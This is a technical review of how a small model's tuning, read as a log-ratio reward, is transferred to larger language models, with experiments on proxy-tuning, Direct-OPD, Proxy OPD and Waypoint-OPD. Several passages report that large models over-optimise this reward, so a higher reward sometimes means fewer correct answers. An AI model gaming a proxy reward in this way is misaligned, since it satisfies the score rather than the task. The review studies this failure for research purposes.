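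### A regulariser meant to improve transfer

Chijiwa and colleagues also tried to make the reward less specific to its source. They converted the rewards for each input into a probability distribution, $\rho=\exp r/\sum_y\exp r$, and subtracted $\alpha$ times its entropy from the loss. Entropy is highest when all answers are equally probable, so a larger $\alpha$ pushes the rewards towards the same value for every answer, which would leave any base model unchanged.

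Their motivation is a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee about performance on new data. They imagine drawing base models at random from some distribution and adding the reward to each. The bound is tighter when the resulting distribution of models stays close to the original one. Nobody can compute that distance for real pretrained models, and a reward that does nothing makes it zero. The bound therefore favors smaller changes to the models but doesn't give a value for $\alpha$.

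As $\alpha$ increased, the rewards became less accurate when used alone as a classifier, but the combined models did not get worse, and some improved. The regulariser may remove predictions that the target can make itself, including those left over from the network's starting point, which would explain this result. But the best $\alpha$ varied with the task and the pretrained models, and Chijiwa and colleagues write that the regulariser "may not be yet practical". A reusable reward is less convenient if a developer must test several values of $\alpha$ on every new target.

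### An explicit module trained by reinforcement learning

A fixed reward for correct answers should transfer better than corrections learned from example answers. In *Universal Reasoner*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5B Qwen2.5 module beside a frozen 3B model. The two models generated solutions from their summed logits, a program scored the solutions, and training updated only the module. They then added the module to a 14B model, without subtracting a small reference model, and report that it improved the larger model's performance.

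This design still depends on the 3B model. Kim and colleagues prove that if the combined model reaches the KL-penalised optimum, the module's log-probability for each token equals the optimal soft value of choosing that token, divided by $\beta$. That soft value is defined with the 3B model supplying the base probabilities for the rest of the solution, so the module can transfer the 3B model's bias against using algebra to the 14B model, as in the earlier two-step example.

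The sum may also still include what the module learned in pretraining. The training loss that Kim and colleagues give penalises distance from the initial combination of the 3B model and the module, not from the 3B model alone, so its optimum still contains the module's initial probabilities as a factor. Subtracting the module's initial log-probabilities would remove this factor but would require running a third model.

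### Training with the large target in the loss

He and colleagues change the small model's loss so that training uses the same combination of models as generation. Writing $s$ for a model's logits and $L$ for the usual classification loss, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\left(s_{\theta}(x)+\alpha_{\mathrm{train}}\left[s_{\mathrm{large}}(x)-s_{\mathrm{small\text{-}base}}(x)\right],\,y\right)\right],$$

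where training changes only the small model's parameters $\theta$. At use, they apply the same formula with a weight $\alpha_{\mathrm{test}}$. Ordinary proxy-tuning is the case $\alpha_{\mathrm{train}}=0$ and $\alpha_{\mathrm{test}}=1$. These weights multiply the difference between the two base models, unlike the earlier weight on the small pair's log-ratio.

If training fits the data exactly, the error at test time is $(\alpha_{\mathrm{test}}-\alpha_{\mathrm{train}})$ times the difference between the two base models' log-odds. Setting $\alpha_{\mathrm{train}}=\alpha_{\mathrm{test}}$ removes this error. The small model alone then no longer fits the data, because it has learned what to add to the large model instead of how to answer by itself.

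He et al. tuned Llama 2 7B for the 13B base model on six tasks: trivia, science questions (ARC-Challenge), common-sense questions, grammatical acceptability (CoLA), paraphrase detection (MRPC) and news topic classification. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | 13B base | 7B tuned alone | Ordinary proxy-tuning | 13B in the loss | 13B tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.8 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 62.8 | 66.6 |
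| ARC-Challenge | 53.9 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 55.9 | 66.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.7 | 75.8 | 74.0 | 76.4 | 81.9 |
| CoLA | 71.0 | 81.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| MRPC | 68.0 | 69.0 | 68.2 | 69.8 | 69.0 |
| AG-News | 64.2 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| Average | 54.9 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 73.0 | 76.5 |

On average, ordinary proxy-tuning gained nothing over the small tuned model, while putting the 13B model in the loss gained 2.4 points. ARC-Challenge is the most informative row because the 13B base model was already better than the tuned 7B model there. Adding the ordinary log-ratio lowered the 13B model's score, as one would expect if the log-ratio corrects mistakes that the 13B model doesn't make. The new loss raised the score, but the test has only 299 questions, and the two methods differ by 17 of them.

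The same change raised average accuracy on eight image classification tasks from 77.2% to 78.4%, with a small CLIP model steering a larger one. Direct tuning reached 84.6%. Predicting an image label takes a single step, and five of the six language tasks ask for one short label, so errors from normalising before the rest of a response is generated should have little effect on these comparisons.

He and colleagues also varied the training and test weights from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy was generally highest when the two were close. On ARC-Challenge, with a test weight of 2.0, a small model trained at 0.2 scored 32.1%, compared with 57.9% for one trained at 2.0. The weights did not have to match exactly, since training at 0.4 and testing at 1.0 gave 58.5%, while using 1.0 for both gave 55.9%. Matched weights near zero did poorly, which makes sense because the combination is then little more than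 the small tuned model.

### Replacing the target with a cheap approximation

Training with the large target model in the loss requires its logits for every training example, which is expensive if the model is only available through a paid interface. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, replace most of the calls to the large model with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates from known points and estimates its own uncertainty. They first obtain the large model's logits for about 1% of the training examples, chosen to differ in both their text and the small model's predictions. During training, the Gaussian process predicts the logits for the other examples, and the algorithm calls the large model again only when the uncertainty is high.

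They tested the methods on eleven classification and multiple-choice tasks with four pairs of models. These are average accuracies in per cent, and the models tuned alone were fully fine-tuned.

| Small model and target | Target, untuned | Small, tuned alone | Ordinary proxy-tuning | Target in the loss | Approximation in the loss | Target, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 55.9 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 88.6 |
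| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 and v0.2 | 77.2 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3, 8B and 14B | 84.9 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 14B and 32B | 79.3 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 94.1 |

Ordinary proxy-tuning did worse than the small tuned model in all four rows, and for Qwen3 it did slightly worse than the untuned target. Putting the target in the loss improved on ordinary proxy-tuning by 1.5 to 7.7 points. The two Mistral models are the same size, so that row shows that changing the base can hurt performance even when the scale stays the same.

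The approximation did as well as the real target with 1.4–1.6% of the calls. It worked even when very crude. On CoLA, Xie and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to two of the 8,551 training examples, and accuracy held up although the predicted logits fell almost on a line. On two other tasks, more calls made the approximation more faithful but did not steadily improve the final accuracy.

Xie and colleagues suggest that the approximation captures the general structure of the large model's predictions and that its noise may act as a regulariser. A simpler possibility is that much of the error in ordinary proxy-tuning is a constant preference for certain labels. If the large model favours "Yes" more than the small base model does, by about the same amount on every question, a few calls are enough to measure the difference. Adding one fixed correction per label to ordinary proxy-tuning would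 test this. If it worked just as well, we could infer little from the gains about the small model's gaps in knowledge.

### What the new loss gives up

The large model can also pass on its errors. Where its predictions are wrong or erratic, the small model has to learn to cancel them, and it may fail to do so on new questions. Xie and colleagues found that accuracy fell when both weights were very high, which they attribute to the small model relying too much on the large one and absorbing its noise. They used a weight of 0.8 and recommend 0.6 to 1.4, whereas He and colleagues suggest 1.2 to 2.0. The safe range therefore seems to depend on the models and tasks.

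A reward fitted to one large model is also wrong for the next. Suppose the large model gives answer A 40% of the time and the data contain it 70% of the time. The fitted reward multiplies the odds of A by 3.5. Adding that reward to a newer model that already gives A 70% of the time would raise the figure to 89%. The developer therefore has to train the small model again and loses the main convenience of a transplant, which is tuning once and reusing the result. Portable Reward Tuning reuses the same reward across models, so the mismatch remains.

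Xie and colleagues also tried their method on Qwen-Plus, a commercial model whose interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. With 31 calls during training, accuracy on a test of whether one sentence implies another rose from 90.9% to between 91.3% and 93.5%, depending on the size of the small model. This is one to seven more correct answers out of 275. The best result used a 14B model that scored 92.4% alone. The method is usable under these restrictions, but the gain is small.

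### How much the wrong reference costs

Comparing ordinary proxy-tuning with the version that includes the target in the loss gives a rough estimate of this drop in performance. In He and colleagues' language tests, ordinary proxy-tuning fell 5.9 points short of direct tuning, and including the target in the loss recovered 2.4 of those points, or 41%. It recovered 17% of the shortfall in their image tests, and between 41% and 91% in Xie and colleagues' four pairs. A mismatched reference can't explain the rest of the shortfall, since the target was in the loss. The small network probably could not learn all the corrections that direct tuning would have made.

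Even the recovered part is not due to the reference alone. With the target in the loss, the small model trains hardest on examples that the combined model gets wrong, so the emphasis of its training changes along with its reference. The baseline from He and colleagues also fixed the weight at one during inference. The formula for the error suggests that a lower weight would have reduced the mismatch without new training, though it would also have reduced the large model's contribution.

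The amount of training also matters. When Xie and colleagues cut the training sets to between 100 and 12,000 examples, ordinary proxy-tuning with the Llama 2 pair averaged 72.5%, compared with 72.9% for their own method and 66.6% for the small tuned model. The gap between the two methods was therefore 0.4 points, compared with 1.9 points on the full datasets. This fits the earlier argument that supervised tuning depends more on the reference as the tuned model approaches the data distribution.

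All the comparisons that include the large target model in the training loss use supervised training, mostly on tasks with one short answer, so they measure the small reference model's effect where it should, in theory, be harmful. With reinforcement learning on a fixed reward, the small reference would cancel in the ideal case, and training against the target should matter less. Testing this would require training the same small model on the same reward twice, once alone and once with the target in the loss.

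## Experiments that train the larger model on the small reward

The decoding methods run the large model alongside one or two smaller networks whenever it generates text. If the large model is instead trained on the small pair's log-ratio, it can run alone afterwards. But training adds the risk that the large model will learn to write more of any kind of text that the reward scores too highly. As its responses change, the small pair then has to score text that neither small model would have written.

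### Matching log-ratios on existing responses

Zhu and colleagues avoided much of this risk in 2024 by training on responses from an existing dataset. Their method, weak-to-strong preference optimisation, computes how much tuning changed the small model's log-probability for each response, and trains the large model to change by a proportional amount. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{large}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}tuned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}base}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right],$$

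where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $|y|$ is the length of the response. As before, $1/\gamma$ is the exponent on the small pair's ratio, so halving $\gamma$ doubles the change in log-probability that the loss asks for.

The loss leaves out the per-prompt constant, so its targets can be impossible to reach. In the earlier example with one right and one wrong answer, tuning multiplied the small model's probability of the right answer by 4.51. With $\gamma=1$, the large model's target is its own probability of 0.60 multiplied by the same factor, which gives 2.7, more than any probability can be. If the dataset contained only the right answer, training would push its probability towards one, past the exact value of 0.92. No single long response has a probability near one, but the targets for different responses to a prompt can still be impossible to satisfy together.

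Zhu and colleagues first tried a reward that means the same thing at every model size. It favoured summaries of length 20 to 30. A Qwen2 7B model trained on a 1.5B pair's log-ratio produced summaries in this range about as often as a 7B model trained directly with reinforcement learning. On everyday dialogue, the 7B model beat one tuned directly with DPO, according to GPT-4o-mini. The method also worked on responses that people had rejected, because the large model learns how far to raise or lower each response rather than imitating it.

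The dialogue test used a $\gamma$ of 0.1, which corresponds to an exponent of 10 in the transplant formula. If the small model's tuning made a response 50% more probable, the exact formula would multiply the large model's probability of that response by about 58 before normalising. The large model still wrote good answers, so training probably stopped far short of the optimum given by the formula.

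Their main results come from open-ended requests, judged by a language model. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 39.7% to 49.6%. The method also reached a length-controlled win rate of 47.0% on AlpacaEval 2. Later experiments covered mathematics and used responses the large model writes during training.

### Training on the large model's own responses

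*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* introduced this approach in July 2026 as Direct-OPD. During training, the large model writes a solution of up to 2,048 tokens to each mathematics problem, and no program checks the answer. At each position, the small tuned and reference models score the 16 tokens to which the large model gives the highest probability. The update makes tokens with a high log-ratio more probable and tokens with a low log-ratio less probable, while a KL penalty keeps the large model near its starting point.

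The main small pair is R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, which is the same model after reinforcement learning. A second pair, Nemotron-1.5B and QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B, came from a different training pipeline. The large models had already learned to reason at length, so the reward is added to finished models rather than base models. Scores are the percentage of correct answers over 32 attempts at each AIME problem.

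| Small pair | Large model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| JustRL | Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| JustRL | R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| QuestA | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| QuestA | R1-Distill-7B | 56.3 | 61.2 | 39.5 | 44.0 |

JustRL-1.5B, the small tuned model, scores 51.3% on AIME 2024. R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B already scored higher before training on its log-ratio. When the researchers instead trained R1-Distill-7B to imitate JustRL-1.5B, the larger model's score fell from 56.7% to about 50%, close to the 51.3% that perfect imitation would have produced. Subtracting the small reference model's log-probabilities therefore removed much of what made the small tuned model a bad training target.

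The large models did not end up indirectly copying the small tuned model. During training, the researchers measured how many of the large model's 16 most probable tokens were also among the small tuned model's top 16. This overlap grew for R1-Distill-7B, which comes from the same series as the small pair. It stayed lower for the Qwen3 models, but their scores improved too.

The researchers also compared the method with reinforcement learning on the large model. They trained R1-Distill-1.5B for up to 1,500 steps and transferred the result to R1-Distill-7B, which scored higher than when they trained the 7B model directly for the same number of steps. On 32 processors, the 1,500 steps took 160 hours for the small model and 320 hours for the large one. The transfer added about four hours on eight processors. This is a useful saving, but the comparison doesn't show that the small reward is as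 good as the large model's own, because reinforcement learning on the 7B model might have needed more steps to reach its best score.

These runs also depart from the theory that justifies the method, which requires a positive KL coefficient $\beta$. The researchers set it to zero when they tuned R1-Distill-1.5B, so the implicit reward depends on when training stopped. Consistent with this, the checkpoint from step 300 gave weaker transfer than those from step 900 onwards.

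### When a higher reward means lower accuracy

The log-ratio is not a reliable reward everywhere, because a large model that earns more of it does not always solve more problems. Direct-OPD tested this by training with several fixed KL coefficients. The best coefficient differed between combinations of models. In some combinations, the run with the highest reward had the best accuracy, while in others a higher reward came with worse accuracy.

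A developer can't calculate the right coefficient in advance, because $r$ and $\beta$ can't be recovered separately from the small checkpoints. But an unknown scale would only make the reward too strong or too weak, which doesn't explain why more reward sometimes led to fewer correct answers. The researchers attribute this to a weak penalty, which lets the large model drift to text that both small models assign low probability. The log-ratio can be very large there, but it no longer indicates which token is better.

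Their experiment with longer training responses supports the same conclusion. After 40 steps with 2,000-token responses, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8% on the two AIME years. With 6,000-token responses it averaged 45.6%, still above its starting score of about 42.6%. The run with longer responses moved the model further in the direction that the small pair rewards, but improved its AIME score less. The researchers suggest that text late in a long response is unlike anything the small pair would write, which makes the log-ratios large and unreliable.

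They call this only a plausible explanation. The comparison used a KL coefficient of 1 throughout, and a coefficient that suits short responses may be too low for long ones. Proxy OPD and Waypoint-OPD, the two later methods described below, allowed training responses of up to 16,384 tokens and still produced large gains, so long responses are not always harmful.

Training on 2,000-token responses made the model favour the tokens that the small pair rewards, and this effect continued far past that length, to about 16,000 tokens into the model's solutions.

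### Adjusting the KL coefficient during training

Since no single coefficient suits every combination, Direct-OPD changes it as training proceeds. After each batch, the algorithm averages the log-ratios of the 16 candidate tokens at every position, weighted by the large model's probabilities. Call the result $\bar r_m$ and the KL coefficient $\alpha_m$. The next coefficient is

$$\alpha_{m+1}=\mathrm{clip}\left(\alpha_m\left(1+0.01\,\mathrm{sgn}(\bar r_m)\right),\;0.5,\;2.5\right).$$

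The coefficient rises by 1% when the average is positive and falls by 1% when it is negative, whatever the average's size, within fixed limits. A positive average means that the large model already favours tokens that the small model's tuning made more probable, so the rule constrains it more. When the average is negative, the large model favours tokens that tuning made less probable, and the rule lets it change more. The adjustment is slow, since doubling the coefficient takes 70 consecutive steps with a positive average.

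In the researchers' runs, the average reward moved towards zero after an initial adjustment. They interpret this as a balanced state in which the log-ratio can still rank tokens but the model doesn't keep pushing the reward higher.

Zero is not a neutral target, though. If the small reference model chose the tokens, the average log-ratio at each position would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}base}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}tuned}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}base}}(a\mid s)}\right]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}base}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}tuned}}\right)\le 0.$$

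If the small tuned model chose them, the average would be a KL divergence with a positive sign. On this measure, a large model with an average of zero falls between the small model before tuning and the small model after tuning, so the rule takes its target from the small pair. A large model might have a negative average only because it phrases correct solutions differently, and the rule would then loosen the penalty without good reason.

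### Changing the size of the small pair

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) independently developed nearly the same method in *Proxy OPD* and varied the size of the small pair. They tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, then trained Qwen3-8B on each pair's log-ratio. Their coefficient $\lambda$ weights the KL penalty relative to the reward. They show that the ideal result at any fixed prefix is the token-by-token transplant with exponent $1/\lambda$, so training in effect stores a decoding rule in the large model's parameters.

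They chose $\lambda$ on mathematics (1.5 for the 1.7B pair and 1.0 for the 4B pair) and used the same values for the other tasks. The figures are average scores in per cent.

| Task | Small pair | Small tuned alone | 8B before | 8B imitating the small tuned model | 8B trained on the log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.7B | 25.5 | 17.3 | 28.3 | 36.6 |
| Mathematics | 4B | 46.5 | 17.3 | 43.6 | 47.5 |
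| Code | 1.7B | 29.0 | 24.1 | 35.8 | 39.2 |
| Code | 4B | 29.9 | 24.1 | 31.9 | 35.3 |
| Instruction following | 1.7B | 46.3 | 30.6 | 47.7 | 45.1 |
| Instruction following | 4B | 56.1 | 30.6 | 54.3 | 56.3 |

In mathematics, the larger (4B) pair raised the 8B model's score by 10.9 points more than the smaller pair did. In code, the smaller pair was better. Its model had gained 16.9 points from 500 steps of tuning, while the 4B model had gained 8.9 from 300 steps. What the small model learned from tuning can therefore matter more than its size.

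The log-ratio beat imitation in every row except instruction following with the 1.7B pair. Imitation might have been at a disadvantage because it has no penalty that keeps the large model near its starting point, so Fu and colleagues repeated the 1.7B mathematics comparison with the same penalty on both methods. At $\lambda=1.5$, the log-ratio scored 50.8% on AIME 2024 and imitation scored 46.2%, so the advantage does not come from the penalty alone.

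They then trained the 8B model with a range of penalties. These are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks.

| $\lambda$ | With the 1.7B pair | With the 4B pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 30.9 |
| 0.75 | – | 44.1 |
| 1.0 | 27.5 | 44.9 |
| 1.1 | – | 45.2 |
| 1.25 | 34.2 | – |
| 1.5 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 1.75 | 35.7 | – |
| 2.0 | 33.6 | – |

The 4B pair worked best with $\lambda$ close to 1, the value that gives the plain transplant formula. The 1.7B pair needed a heavier penalty, as one would expect if its log-ratios contain more errors. Its log-ratios might also be larger, which would call for a heavier penalty even if they were just as accurate. But a difference in scale can't explain why the best result with the 1.7B pair was eight points lower.

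Training the 8B model on the 4B pair's reward with no penalty reduced its accuracy to zero. Without a penalty, the best policy for the training objective always picks the token with the highest log-ratio. If each log-ratio were exactly the change in the small base model's soft value, this policy would reach a correct answer whenever the small base model had any chance of finding one. The exponentiated soft value of a prefix is an average over possible next tokens, so the best next token never has a lower soft value than the prefix, and the soft value would never fall during a response. The zero accuracy therefore suggests that the highest log-ratios belong to tokens that do not lead to a correct answer, unless the training became unstable for some other reason.

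Another experiment by Fu and colleagues helps to separate the limits of the small reference model from those of its tuning. They trained the 1.7B model on the 4B pair's log-ratio, then trained the 8B model on the resulting change in the 1.7B model. The 8B model averaged 43.9% on the four main mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.6% when the 1.7B model had learned through its own reinforcement learning. Both runs used the same small reference model, so much of the 1.7B pair's disadvantage came from its reinforcement learning, which had produced a worse reward than the small model could represent. The runs used different penalties, so the 7.3-point difference is only a rough measure of this effect.

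Tuning the 8B model directly for 400 steps gave an average of 44.5%, less than the 47.5% it reached with the 4B pair's reward after 500 steps of tuning. Direct tuning scored higher on both years of AIME, by 2.7 and 1.1 points, and lower on both rounds of HMMT, another competition. Fu and colleagues judge from the training curves that direct tuning produces a better reward in a similar number of steps, and that the 4B model needed 1,200 steps to catch up.

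They also used the directly tuned 8B model to compare the two rewards. They took 2,048 responses from the untuned 8B model and calculated each token's log-ratio under the 1.7B pair and under the 8B pair. The median correlation within a response was 0.637, so the small pair's values accounted for about 40% of the variation in the large pair's. The median rank correlation was only 0.319. The two pairs seem to agree mainly on the few tokens where tuning made a large difference, and much less on how to order the rest.

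That test is stricter than Ouyang and colleagues' cosine similarities because it covers only tokens that the large model wrote. It still doesn't measure agreement on whole responses, but disagreement about single tokens matters for training methods that credit each token only with its own log-ratio.

### Keeping only the tokens where tuning changed the small model

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*, explain how the log-ratio can mislead outside the small models' support. In an example with invented numbers, the large model is choosing between tokens A and B. The small reference model gives each a probability of 0.4, and tuning changes these to 0.6 and 0.2, so the log-ratios are +0.41 and −0.69. Dividing all four probabilities by 1,000 leaves the log-ratios unchanged, so Direct-OPD makes the same update, even though both small models would now almost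 always write something else at that point.

The small model rarely samples such tokens in training, so nothing corrects their log-ratios. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure how much tuning changed the small model's predictions at each position, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

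Here $P$ and $Q$ are the next-token probabilities before and after tuning, with all tokens outside the large model's top 16 counted as a single token. In the invented example, the divergence is 0.027 with the original probabilities and 0.000027 after the division. The selective version of Direct-OPD trains only on the 10% of positions in each response with the highest divergence.

They tested it with the JustRL and QuestA pairs. They used AIME 2024 and 2025 to decide which checkpoint to keep, then tested that checkpoint on 93 problems from competitions held after all the large models were released. The scores are percentages of correct answers on those problems.

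| Large model | Before | JustRL pair, all positions | JustRL pair, selected | QuestA pair, all positions | QuestA pair, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.3 | 36.4 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.7 | 54.6 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.4 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 55.4 | 57.1 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 35.6 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 37.6 | 38.6 |

Selection improved the average by 0.95 points (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.54). The interval covers variation between problems but not between training runs, because each setting was trained only once.

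The columns for all positions also provide an independent check on Direct-OPD. The method still helped on new problems in seven of the eight settings, but by less than the AIME results suggest. With the JustRL pair, Qwen3-4B gained 4.9 points on AIME 2024 but only 1.5 on the new problems. Among the Qwen3 models, the gain from that pair shrank from 5.1 points at 1.7B to 1.1 at 8B. The result also depended on when training stopped. After 300 steps with the adaptive KL rule, Qwen3-4B averaged 67.2% on the two AIME years, down from 69.2% before training.

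To see which positions cause the trouble, Zhao and colleagues sorted the positions in each response into ten equal groups by divergence and trained a separate Qwen3-1.7B on each group. Accuracy generally rose with divergence. The group with the highest divergence reached 52.9% on the two AIME years, compared with 51.3% for all positions and 43.0% before training. The three groups with the lowest divergence all finished below the starting score, and training on either of the lowest two made the model collapse. Training on a random tenth of positions reached 51.2%, about the same as training on all of them, so the smaller number of positions does not explain the low-divergence groups' poor results.

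This is strong evidence that the log-ratio is a bad guide where tuning barely changed the small model. It is weaker evidence about text outside the small models' support, because the divergence is also low when both small models assign the candidates similarly high probabilities. In one masked position, the small reference model gave the token "5" a probability of 0.12, so the token was within its support, and tuning reduced that probability to 0.00002.

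A large change can also be for the worse. In one solution, the large model had to classify 6 as odd or even. Tuning had raised the small model's probability of the wrong answer, "odd", by about 0.41, and the selection kept that position because the change was large. Zhao and colleagues note that their score measures only how much tuning changed the small model, not whether the change was correct.

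### Gating changes that reversed during tuning

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Waypoint-OPD*, use the history of the small model's training to identify unreliable log-ratios. They save a checkpoint halfway through reinforcement learning and split each log-ratio into the change before the checkpoint and the change after it. Suppose the first half of training raised the log-odds of token A over token B by 2 and the second half lowered them by 1. The final log-ratio still favours A by 1, but the small model was moving away from A when training ended.

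At each position, the method computes the cosine similarity between the early and late changes over the large model's 16 most probable tokens, after subtracting the average change and weighting each token by its probability. It multiplies the reward by this similarity, or by zero if the similarity is negative. In the example, the changes point in opposite directions, so the position has no effect on training. If each half had contributed 0.5, the method would have used the full log-ratio. The method also scales these multipliers to keep their average size steady from batch to batch.

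Hou and colleagues tuned Qwen3-4B for 1,200 steps and used the resulting implicit reward to train three larger models. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, the gate raised the 8B model's score from 54.0% with Direct-OPD to 56.1%, and the 14B model's from 57.6% to 59.2%. The score of a 30B mixture-of-experts model, which uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, rose from 56.0% to 57.9%. The tuned 4B model itself scored 56.1%, so the best result was only 3.1 points above the model that supplied the reward. Before training, the three larger models scored between 26% and 28%, barely above the 4B model's 24.8%, so their starting scores showed little extra ability for the method to build on. The experiments also included no directly tuned versions of the larger models to show what scores they could have reached.

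They then changed one part of the method at a time, using the 8B model.

| Version | Average over seven mathematics benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 56.1 |
| Without the steadying factor | 55.2 |
| Direct-OPD | 54.0 |
| Without the gate | 53.5 |
| Gate values shuffled between positions | 51.2 |

Shuffling the gate values across positions did worse than using no gate, so the benefit depends on weakening the reward in the right places. Using the checkpoint from step 500 or 700 instead of 600 changed the average by less than 0.1 points.

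The gate removed the reward at 7.3% of positions in the first 20 training steps and at 16.6% in the last 20. The three small checkpoints stayed fixed, so the increase must come from changes in the large model's text and its candidate tokens. Training may have moved the large model towards text where the small pair is a less consistent guide. Or the large model may have already settled the choices on which the small model's training was consistent, leaving those on which it was not.

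In theory, how the small model reaches an optimum doesn't matter, because the final checkpoint contains the whole reward. A late reversal could even correct an early mistake, in which case the gate discards good information. The gate helps anyway, which suggests that the small tuned models in these experiments are some way from an exact optimum. Fu and colleagues, Hou and colleagues, and the Direct-OPD researchers all tuned their small models without a KL penalty, so those models had no such optimum to reach.

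### From mathematics to factual and open-ended tasks

Mathematics with checkable answers is a favourable test because the intended reward is the same at every model size. The failures above occurred despite this, and tasks where the intended reward differs between model sizes should add to them.

Checkable answers also help researchers avoid the failures. The methods work only with a suitable KL penalty and, in some runs, only if training stops in time. The researchers found the right penalty and stopping point by counting correct answers. For open-ended requests, they would need people or another model to judge the large model's responses. With enough of those judgements, a developer could train the large model on them directly and would need the small reward less.

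For their instruction-following test, Fu and colleagues kept the penalty $\lambda$ that had worked for mathematics. The 8B model trained on the 1.7B pair's reward scored 45.1%, slightly below the 1.7B tuned model. With the 4B pair, the 8B model scored only 0.2 points higher than the small tuned model. A different penalty might have worked better, but these results show no benefit from the larger model's extra ability.

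Factual questions could cause a problem that none of these safeguards would catch. In the invented example, a small model learned to answer "I don't know" to a question that the large model usually gets right. If each answer were a single token, the Jensen–Shannon divergence at that position would be 0.29. This is well above the cutoff of 0.067 in a response that Zhao and colleagues examined, so their selection would probably keep such a position. The gate in Waypoint-OPD would leave the reward at full strength if the small model had learned to abstain steadily throughout its training. Both filters are meant to detect weak or inconsistent changes in the small model, but this change is strong, consistent and right for the small model.

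A heavier penalty would reduce the damage, as a lower weight does in decoding, but the large model would still abstain 34% of the time under the exact formula with $\lambda=1.5$. It might also learn to abstain on similar questions it never saw in training, because training changes its parameters.

Zhu and colleagues' results are the best evidence that training on a small model's reward can work for open-ended requests. They also report that the large model kept its performance on common-sense and mathematics tests, so the training did not cause a broad loss of knowledge. But the judge compared answers to general requests, which would rarely include questions that the 7B model can answer and the 1.5B model cannot. The small model's lack of knowledge would do the most harm on those questions.
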